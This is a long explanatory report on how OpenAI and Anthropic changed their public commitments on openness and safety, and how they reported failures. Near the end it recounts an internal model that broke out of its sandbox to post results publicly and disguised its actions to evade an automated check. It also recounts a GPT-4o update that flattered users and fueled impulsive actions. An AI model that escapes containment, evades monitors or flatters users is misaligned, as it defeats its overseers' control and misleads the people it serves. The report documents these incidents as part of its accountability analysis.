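After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model for almost six years. During that time, two of its leaders said the company had been wrong about openness. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, said in March 2023 that it had shared its research too openly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in January 2025 that he thought it had kept too much closed.

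### What OpenAI promised

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. OpenAI did not promise to publish everything, but it did not mention any circumstances in which it would withhold research.

OpenAI soon made firmer commitments. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the US tax authority in 2016 that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", and that it would release software under open source licenses. It also said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. OpenAI wrote on an early version of its About page, probably from 2017, that it would "not keep information private for private benefit",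 but that it expected to create formal processes later for withholding technology that raised safety concerns.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it recalled a prediction from its Charter of April 2018. OpenAI was still publishing most of its AI research then, but it expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns" and to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. The Charter describes competition as a danger, not as a reason to publish less. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it.

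### Sutskever and GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's test results but withheld its size, training data, training method and the computing power used. In the technical report, OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The Charter had not given the first, competition, as a reason for withholding research.

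Vincent asked Sutskever about both reasons in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview The Verge published the day after the launch. Sutskever said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became capable of helping people do great harm. He also told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly a response to competition.

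Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever answered. "Flat out, we were wrong." He gave only the safety reason here. If AGI was going to be extremely powerful, he said, it made no sense to open-source it, and this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

By Sutskever's own account, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 mainly to protect its lead, and the danger was mostly still to come. Someone who read only the famous quotation would think OpenAI did it because it had learned how dangerous openness was. His admission is blunt, but the mistake he admits is a flattering one, since it amounts to having been too generous. He did not name any research that OpenAI should have kept back or anyone whom its openness had harmed. He also did not mention the old promise not to keep information private for private benefit, which secrecy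 for competitive reasons seems to break. OpenAI could argue that it needed revenue to pursue its mission at all, so protecting its product served everyone, but that is a different argument from safety and much less likely to impress the researchers who were complaining.

Their complaints were mostly practical. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what OpenAI had trained it on. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that a company was entitled to keep such secrets, but worried that outside researchers couldn't suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever conceded that letting more people study the models had merit, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some institutions access.

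Others suspected a legal motive, because artists and a photo agency were already suing developers of image generators over their training data. Sutskever said that OpenAI kept its data private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material. If fear of lawsuits did play a part, OpenAI could hardly have admitted it.

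### Altman and DeepSeek

Altman had explained the secrecy differently from Sutskever. After GPT-3, and even more after GPT-4, OpenAI mostly limited its open releases to smaller projects such as the speech recognition model Whisper. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*, Altman gave safety as the main reason at the time.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1, a model it presented as cheap, powerful and open. On January 31, Altman took questions on Reddit, and somebody asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. In his answer, preserved by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI was discussing it and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said OpenAI needed a different open source strategy, but not everyone there shared his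 view and it was not the company's highest priority.

Altman was careful to speak only for himself, but Fortune left the word "personally" out of its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Readers of the headline would reasonably have taken his opinion for an admission by the company.

The admission is also vague. Altman did not say when the mistake began, which models OpenAI should have released, or whom its secrecy had harmed. "The wrong side of history" could mean that OpenAI had behaved badly, or just that it had backed the losing strategy. The rest of the session fits the second reading better. Altman called DeepSeek's model very good and predicted that OpenAI's lead would be smaller than in previous years. Secrecy helps a company less when a rival is giving away a model nearly as good, so competition, which Sutskever had cited as a reason to close,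 was probably also part of the reason to reopen.

It is possible to make the two admissions fit together, but only by narrowing them. Sutskever was thinking mainly of AGI and Altman of the models OpenAI had already built, and a developer could sensibly publish its weaker models while withholding dangerous ones. But Sutskever did not limit himself to AGI. He said that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise" and expected everyone to agree before long. Less than two years later, the company's own chief executive did not. (Sutskever had left OpenAI in May 2024.)

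### What gpt-oss opened

Altman promised an open model in March 2025, and OpenAI postponed it from July to August, according to VentureBeat (2025). On August 5 it released two models, which *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It came close to OpenAI's o4-mini on reasoning tests and can run on a single 80-gigabyte processor. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, performed about as well as o3-mini, and needs 16 gigabytes of memory. The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use and modify both models, including for profit.

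OpenAI disclosed much more about these models than about GPT-4, including the number of parameters and layers and how it had arranged them. But it described the training data only as mostly English text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. United Nations University's *OpenAI's Strategic Shift* points out that the training code and datasets remained proprietary. Outsiders can run the models, alter them and study their behavior, but they cannot repeat the training or check what went into it. Schmidt's 2023 complaint therefore remains largely unanswered.

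OpenAI also did not publish the weights of its strongest models, including o3 and the other leading internal systems whose techniques it had used to train gpt-oss. Developers who wanted a model that could handle more than text still had to use its paid service. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company was keeping its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps". VentureBeat asked why a company with 700 million weekly users would give away models that earned it nothing. One reason may be that these models could compete with other developers' free models without replacing the ones OpenAI sold.

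OpenAI did address the danger Sutskever had raised. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI did this itself before publishing the weights. It fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity material until the model stopped refusing dangerous requests, then measured its capabilities. Even after this training, the model did not reach the "high" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying dangerous abilities. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI says it adopted many of their recommendations.

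A test like this is a better basis for a decision than a general belief that openness is wise or unwise, because a model can pass or fail it. The result covers only those two models, though, and a more capable one could fail. If OpenAI keeps applying this standard, it will publish weights only for models that are fairly harmless. In practice, that would put it closer to Sutskever's position on powerful AI than Altman's remark suggested.

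### The official version

Neither man's admission appears in OpenAI's main official statements on openness, which describe the same years as a steady pursuit of one mission. In a March 2024 post about its dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had pursued its mission "every step of the way". It mentioned its open-source contributions but emphasized access to its products more, such as the free version of ChatGPT. It came closest to an admission when it said that building AGI would take far more money than the founders had first imagined.

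Sutskever and Altman both signed that post, Sutskever a year after he told Vincent that OpenAI had been flat out wrong, and Altman ten months before he said the company had been on the wrong side of history. Their statements don't strictly contradict the post, because someone can pursue the right goal by the wrong means. But a reader of the post would not learn that either of them thought OpenAI had made a mistake about openness.

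OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), the statement that accompanied gpt-oss, went further and called support for open models "a consistent theme in our work". As evidence, it quoted OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which called the choice between open and closed source a false one. That submission was only five months old and was written after Altman had called for a different strategy. The statement also listed earlier open releases, including Whisper and GPT-2. These are fair examples, but it didn't mention the long gap in open releases of language models. Much of the statement was about American influence, and it argued that governments that adopt American models are less likely to depend on models from authoritarian countries.

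| Date | Document | Position on openness | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founding announcement | Researchers encouraged to publish | None mentioned |
| About 2017 | About page | No secrecy for private benefit | Safety |
| April 2018 | Charter | Most research published, less in future | Safety and security |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 report | Size, data and methods withheld | Competition and safety |
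| August 2025 | Statement on gpt-oss | Both open and closed models needed | Not discussed |
| June 2026 | Public policy agenda | Technology "freely and safely accessible" | Not discussed |

OpenAI has described changes to its corporate structure in a similar way. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) called its history nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change.

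OpenAI's policy on open weights in 2026 is unclear. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promises to resist the concentration of power and make its technology freely accessible, but it supports this with figures about who uses its products and does not mention open weights. The agenda covers only some of the company's priorities, so the omission does not mean that OpenAI has reversed itself again. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* quotes principles Altman published that April, in which he foresees periods when OpenAI might "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI took this to mean that the company might restrict access to its models for safety or security.

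One of the five principles in the June agenda is "adaptability", a readiness to update positions as OpenAI learns more. That is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it would also let OpenAI stop releasing open models, or release many more, and describe either decision as consistent with its principles.

### What the founders wrote to each other

The early emails help show whether OpenAI really changed its mind or had planned to become less open all along. They became public after Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those released in court and by OpenAI itself. The collection is not a neutral sample, because the two sides chose which messages to release and some passages are blacked out, but the founders wrote the messages years before anyone needed to defend GPT-4.

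In June 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that they keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back, and Musk agreed. In a November email, three weeks before the founding announcement, Altman described planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI published this email in a second post about Musk. The founders therefore had exceptions to openness in mind from the beginning, although they did not mention them in the announcement.

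Sutskever was more explicit in January 2016, after Musk forwarded him a warning that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger. (Internal Tech Emails, which reproduces the exchange, gives the sender's name as Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind.) Sutskever argued that if AI suddenly became far more capable, and a safe version was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would let someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe version. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup."

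In the same sentence, Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its March 2024 post, it stopped just before those words. The omission is awkward because the words suggest that the company's early openness was partly a way to attract staff. Musk had similarly said that the "whole point" of the founding announcement was to attract top talent. By January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was telling Musk "We don't encourage paper writing", although OpenAI had publicly promised to encourage its researchers to publish. That promise also covered blog posts and code, but few readers would have guessed from it that OpenAI did not encourage papers.

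Sutskever's 2023 admission that "we were wrong" is puzzling in light of his 2016 email. He thought then that OpenAI should be open at first and more secretive as AI advanced, and by 2023 it had done that, so on that view its early openness was not a mistake. He may have come to believe that OpenAI should have closed sooner, or he may have been talking about its public ideals and not the founders' private plans. In either case, he presented the change as a lesson learned, although he had foreseen much of it seven years earlier.

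The founders shared some of this plan with people outside OpenAI, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI concealed its intention to withhold dangerous work. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but perhaps not later, for example if a technology was dangerous. Two years later, OpenAI said publicly in its Charter that it expected to publish less.

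The company is harder to defend on competition. None of the emails from 2015 or 2016 in the collection proposes withholding research to keep rivals from copying it. That argument appears in January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's company Tesla, wrote to Musk about Google's advantages. He warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete, its open research might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was exactly right. Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter that gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. OpenAI's leaders had seen Karpathy's argument by then, but we don't know whether they accepted it.

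### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawyers used OpenAI's past statements against it. Metz (2024) reported that Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission to create open-source technology by growing too close to Microsoft, and that OpenAI told its staff it "categorically disagrees". In the complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), Musk contrasted the promise on OpenAI's website that AGI would benefit all of humanity with what he called a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

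OpenAI answered by publishing emails, including Musk's reply of "Yup" to Sutskever. The Decoder questioned whether "Yup" clearly endorsed Sutskever's argument. But Musk also approved Brockman's answer to Wired and replied "Sounds fine" to the draft Charter, so he would have struggled to show that nobody had told him OpenAI might publish less.

The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. According to Ruwitch (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

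The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. OpenAI avoided a ruling against it, but no ruling established that it had been entitled to become less open. It also spent more than two years defending itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the case had hurt both sides, although OpenAI was by then worth $852 billion.

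These problems came mainly from OpenAI's promises and its later actions, and it is unclear whether either confession made them worse. Altman made his while the suit was pending, which may be one reason he wrote "personally". A formal statement by OpenAI that it had been wrong to abandon openness would have helped the plaintiff, who was accusing it of exactly that.

Disclosing a change early can also protect a company in court, because people who learn of it promptly have less excuse for waiting years to sue. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the finding that Musk sued too late depended on when he knew of the harm he alleged. Altman had sent him the Charter in 2018 and the plan for a profit-making company in 2019, both before publication, and this early notice probably helped OpenAI. A company's lawyers may therefore welcome an announcement that its policy has changed,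 but still object to saying that the old policy was a mistake.

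## Anthropic reports lapses in its safety policy and rewrites its promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally let the company build more capable AI models only if it had safeguards to match. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had not fully complied with the policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy's most important rule, withdrawing its general promise to pause when its safeguards were not ready.

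### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the levels the US government uses for handling dangerous germs. For each level, it described the capabilities that would put a model there and the safeguards the model would then need. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and other leading models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not yet make a catastrophe noticeably more likely. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic would then have to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state hackers could steal the model. It could release the model only if leading experts tried to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. Anthropic did not define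 ASL-4, but promised to work out the warning signs of that level before it trained any ASL-3 model.

Under this scheme, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply with the safeguards. It warned that complying might require research breakthroughs, and committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause.

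Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if less careful companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do the same, because that reasoning could start a race to the bottom. It foresaw loosening its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless use of AI was about to cause a global catastrophe.

In its announcement, Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and expected to correct them. Its board had to approve any change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Readers therefore knew from the start that the policy could change, but they had less reason to expect Anthropic to drop its promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, which it still called its "core commitment" in October 2024.

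### Four lapses in the first year

Anthropic first discussed the policy's weaknesses in May 2024, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. It conceded that parts of the policy were ambiguous and that very specific requirements were unlikely to last. It also argued, with good reason, that such requirements make it harder for commercial pressure to relax the standard later, because the company has decided in advance which test results would be intolerable.

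Anthropic disclosed the lapses that October, when it published a revised policy and the results of its first compliance review. Anthropic (2026) lists four of them on the policy's update page. One concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test, for instance by asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

Another concerned a safety buffer that was supposed to stop a model from becoming dangerous between tests. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would then be tested again after a fourfold increase, before it reached the sixfold increase that could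 make it dangerous.

| What the 2023 policy required | What happened | Anthropic's judgment | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests every three months | The latest tests finished three days late | The extra time made the tests better | Doubled the interval to six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Staff used other tasks without revising the policy | The new tasks were a stronger test, and the policy was ambiguous | Clarified the policy |
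| Testing with close to the best elicitation techniques | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Low risk of having substantially underestimated the model | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests that allow for a sixfold buffer | Staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to do this | Minimal risk at present | Dropped the figure |

Anthropic seems to have made this disclosure voluntarily, and it is specific enough to be useful. The late tests are trivial, but the buffer problem is more serious because the testing schedule depended on the buffer. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so in at least one area it had made a promise it did not know how to keep.

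Anthropic was less candid in the blog post that most people would have read, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It mentioned the three days, the autonomy tasks and the elicitation there, but not the buffer. It also wrote that standard techniques might have drawn out "slightly better" performance, whereas on the update page it admitted that some tests had lacked "basic" techniques.

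Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, but it had no outside reviewer to confirm this. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. For elicitation, it mainly tried to follow the old rule more closely. In the other cases, it changed or clarified the rule so that the same conduct would no longer count as a lapse. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the new testing schedule was weaker than the old one and that a promise to test models "routinely" was too vague. Anthropic had already justified the new schedule in the revised policy's changelog, writing that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. That is plausible, but missing a deadline by three days does not clearly show that the company needed another three months.

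The update page runs to May 2026 and contains no second list of lapses. In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible noncompliance. The 2026 version says only that the company "may" give public notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. But Anthropic must now discuss noteworthy departures from its safeguards in regular risk reports, which partly makes up for the weaker wording.

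### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic had qualified the promise before withdrawing it. The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), allowed temporary measures when the full safeguards were not ready, provided they gave the same level of assurance. In a footnote, Anthropic also said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the overall risk. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

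The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The initial test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

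| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What it wrote about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safeguards for a model's level | Their risks do not excuse its own, except perhaps in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Before training a model at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is ready | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
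| February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not | It cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations alone |
| July 2026 | The same two cases, though it "would strongly consider pausing" in others | Unchanged |

Neither case covers a race in which a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop in such a race, when a company would be most tempted to continue. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the danger anyway, it must explain this in a public report and get explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

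The main new obligation is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what Anthropic's models can do, how people might misuse them, what protects against that, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade its own progress. It calls these goals public targets, not "hard commitments". An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and the public version leaves out important information.

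### What Anthropic learned, and what it only expected

Anthropic (2026) offered an "honest assessment" of the old policy in its post about the new version. It counted as successes that the policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, that it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic then gave different kinds of reasons for what had gone wrong.

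Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but learned from experience that it often could not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also learned that detailed lists of required safeguards were too rigid.

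These lessons are believable, but they do not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. The 2025 policy already dealt with uncertainty, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. By Anthropic's account, the uncertainty did damage its attempt to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also described a change in political conditions. It had hoped that by the time models became very capable, governments would see the danger and help put in place safeguards that one company could not manage alone. Instead, governments were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth, and discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level in the US. Anthropic was therefore describing its own mistaken forecast as well as a change in the world.

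As an example of a safeguard that one company can't achieve alone, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights, SL5, as "currently not possible". The example is a little misleading, because even for the most demanding threshold in the new policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had also warned in 2023 that compliance might require breakthroughs. It treated that difficulty as a reason to promise a pause then, but as a reason not to promise one in 2026.

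Anthropic's remaining reason for abandoning the pause was that it expected rivals not to follow. It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

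This argument conflicts with the 2023 footnote. Anthropic believed then that a company that excused its own risks by pointing to other companies' models would encourage a race to the bottom. It now believes that a company that ignores what others are doing may make things worse. Either view could be right, depending on whether a pause by one leading company would lead the others to slow down, out of shame or reassurance, or would just let them take its customers. Anthropic presented no evidence on that question and did not mention that it had once argued the opposite.

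### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone might have joined Anthropic or defended it because they believed it would stop if it had to. One critic on LessWrong said that Anthropic employees they had talked to over several years had certainly not described the policy as binding only if competitors made the same commitment.

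The timing partly supports the critics. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the warning signs of ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In May it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote on its update page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and two weeks later it rewrote the policy.

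Anthropic disclosed all of these changes, though not always prominently. Its update page described the March 2025 revision as adding a commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but only the policy's changelog showed that Anthropic had also dropped a commitment. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article in the publication Obsolete that was also posted on the EA Forum, asked what a commitment means if a company can go back on it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, citing the required board approval.

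Defenders of the 2026 rewrite distinguish between violating a policy and updating it. One argued on LessWrong that Anthropic would violate the new version if, for example, it knowingly published a misleading Risk Report or failed to pause when it was clearly in the lead, but that replacing the old version through the proper procedure was completely different. This is correct under the rules, but the critics' complaint is about trust. People who relied on the old promise lost the same thing whether Anthropic violated it or followed the procedure for replacing it.

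The better defense of the change is that Anthropic should openly withdraw a promise it does not expect to keep. The alternative Anthropic described was to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, which it thought would undermine the spirit of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that, on balance, a company should admit its limits openly rather than hold on to promises it won't honor. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It valued the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

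Anthropic withdrew the promise when it could already see that the promise might require a pause, but before it did. The company more or less acknowledged this when it wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Withdrawing the promise early was more honest than breaking it and explaining afterward, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

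### What staff wrote for themselves

An Anthropic employee, writing on the EA Forum the same day in a personal capacity, was more direct than the company about what readers would dislike. The employee expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments, and conceded that the old policy had easily given the impression that the company was binding itself. Anthropic's own post explained the new version without discussing that impression or using the word "pause".

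The employee also defended the company, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The first claim is true. The second is true of the 2025 version, but the 2023 version contained no such warning, only the exception for an extreme emergency and the footnote rejecting comparisons with rivals. Anthropic's official account, by contrast, overstates the earlier commitment. In the new policy, Anthropic wrote that the previous one had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to" what other developers did, and did not mention the 2025 footnote that contradicts this.

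In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on his personal website, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's own policy contained such a requirement until February.

### Revisions and a delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to. By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. The new wording gives some indication of Anthropic's intentions but does not commit it to pausing.

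Other revisions affected who can check Anthropic's work. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic agreed to disclose in general terms when it leaves something out of the public version. But it also stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Anthropic had originally described the large number of employees who would see the full report as a safeguard against misleading omissions, and this change weakened it.

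Anthropic has also kept adjusting the threshold for automated AI research, and admitted in July that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if the overall rate of progress is steady or falling, even if AI is doing a great deal to speed up research. Anthropic reasons that the existing trend would probably continue in that case.

At least one outsider has accused Anthropic of breaking the new policy. In April 2026 the company gave 40 more organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model some partners had already been using for several weeks. The news site gentic.news reported an analysis arguing that if the April release counted as public, the earlier one did too, so Anthropic should have published its discussion of the model's risks sooner. The argument depends on how many customers make a release public, which is debatable.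 In late May Anthropic revised its rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports, without mentioning the accusation on its update page.

Anthropic has graded itself well so far. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed a goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons. The system had to match or exceed what outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program could find, and Anthropic made the comparison itself. The company has also set a deadline for proposing policies on the speed of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

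On November 30, 2026, after a year in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems, Anthropic delayed its next leading model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. As Anthropic's defenders would expect, the decision shows that the company can hold back a model without a general promise to do so. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if stopping were expensive. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, even as criticism from the AI safety community was mounting, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week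 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

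## Incident reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the reports that law requires

Anthropic's six-week delay followed a summer in which AI agents got into outside computer systems, or tried to, during tests by companies and a government institute. OpenAI and Anthropic both published post-mortems on such incidents, and OpenAI had published one on a more ordinary product failure the year before. In a post-mortem, a company can attribute the failure to the model, to the process for training and testing it, or to a decision by management. Naming the decision is the most informative, as with CEA's staff shortages.

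### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

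In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said sycophantic answers could be unsettling and cause distress. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" but compared the longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the follow-up, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health.

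OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, and OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

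The update passed OpenAI's usual tests of behavior. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI measured how a small number of users responded to it. If people like being flattered, a test that counts their approval will not detect flattery, so the A/B test had much the same weakness as the new training signal. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for it before launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had liked it. OpenAI later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

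OpenAI blamed the training, the tests and its own decision to release the update. It did not say who made that decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether it was rushed. It also did not estimate how many people had used the sycophantic version or say whether any of them had been harmed. Loud complaints from users had prompted the admission, and OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update properly.

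OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to explain the known limitations of small updates. Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes, but they can't see whether testers' doubts have stopped a launch since then.

### A model that kept trying

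OpenAI was less critical of itself in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which it published in July 2026. The post is about an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then published the results on a public website. In another case, it disguised its actions to avoid detection by an automated check. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole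 sequence of actions and can interrupt it.

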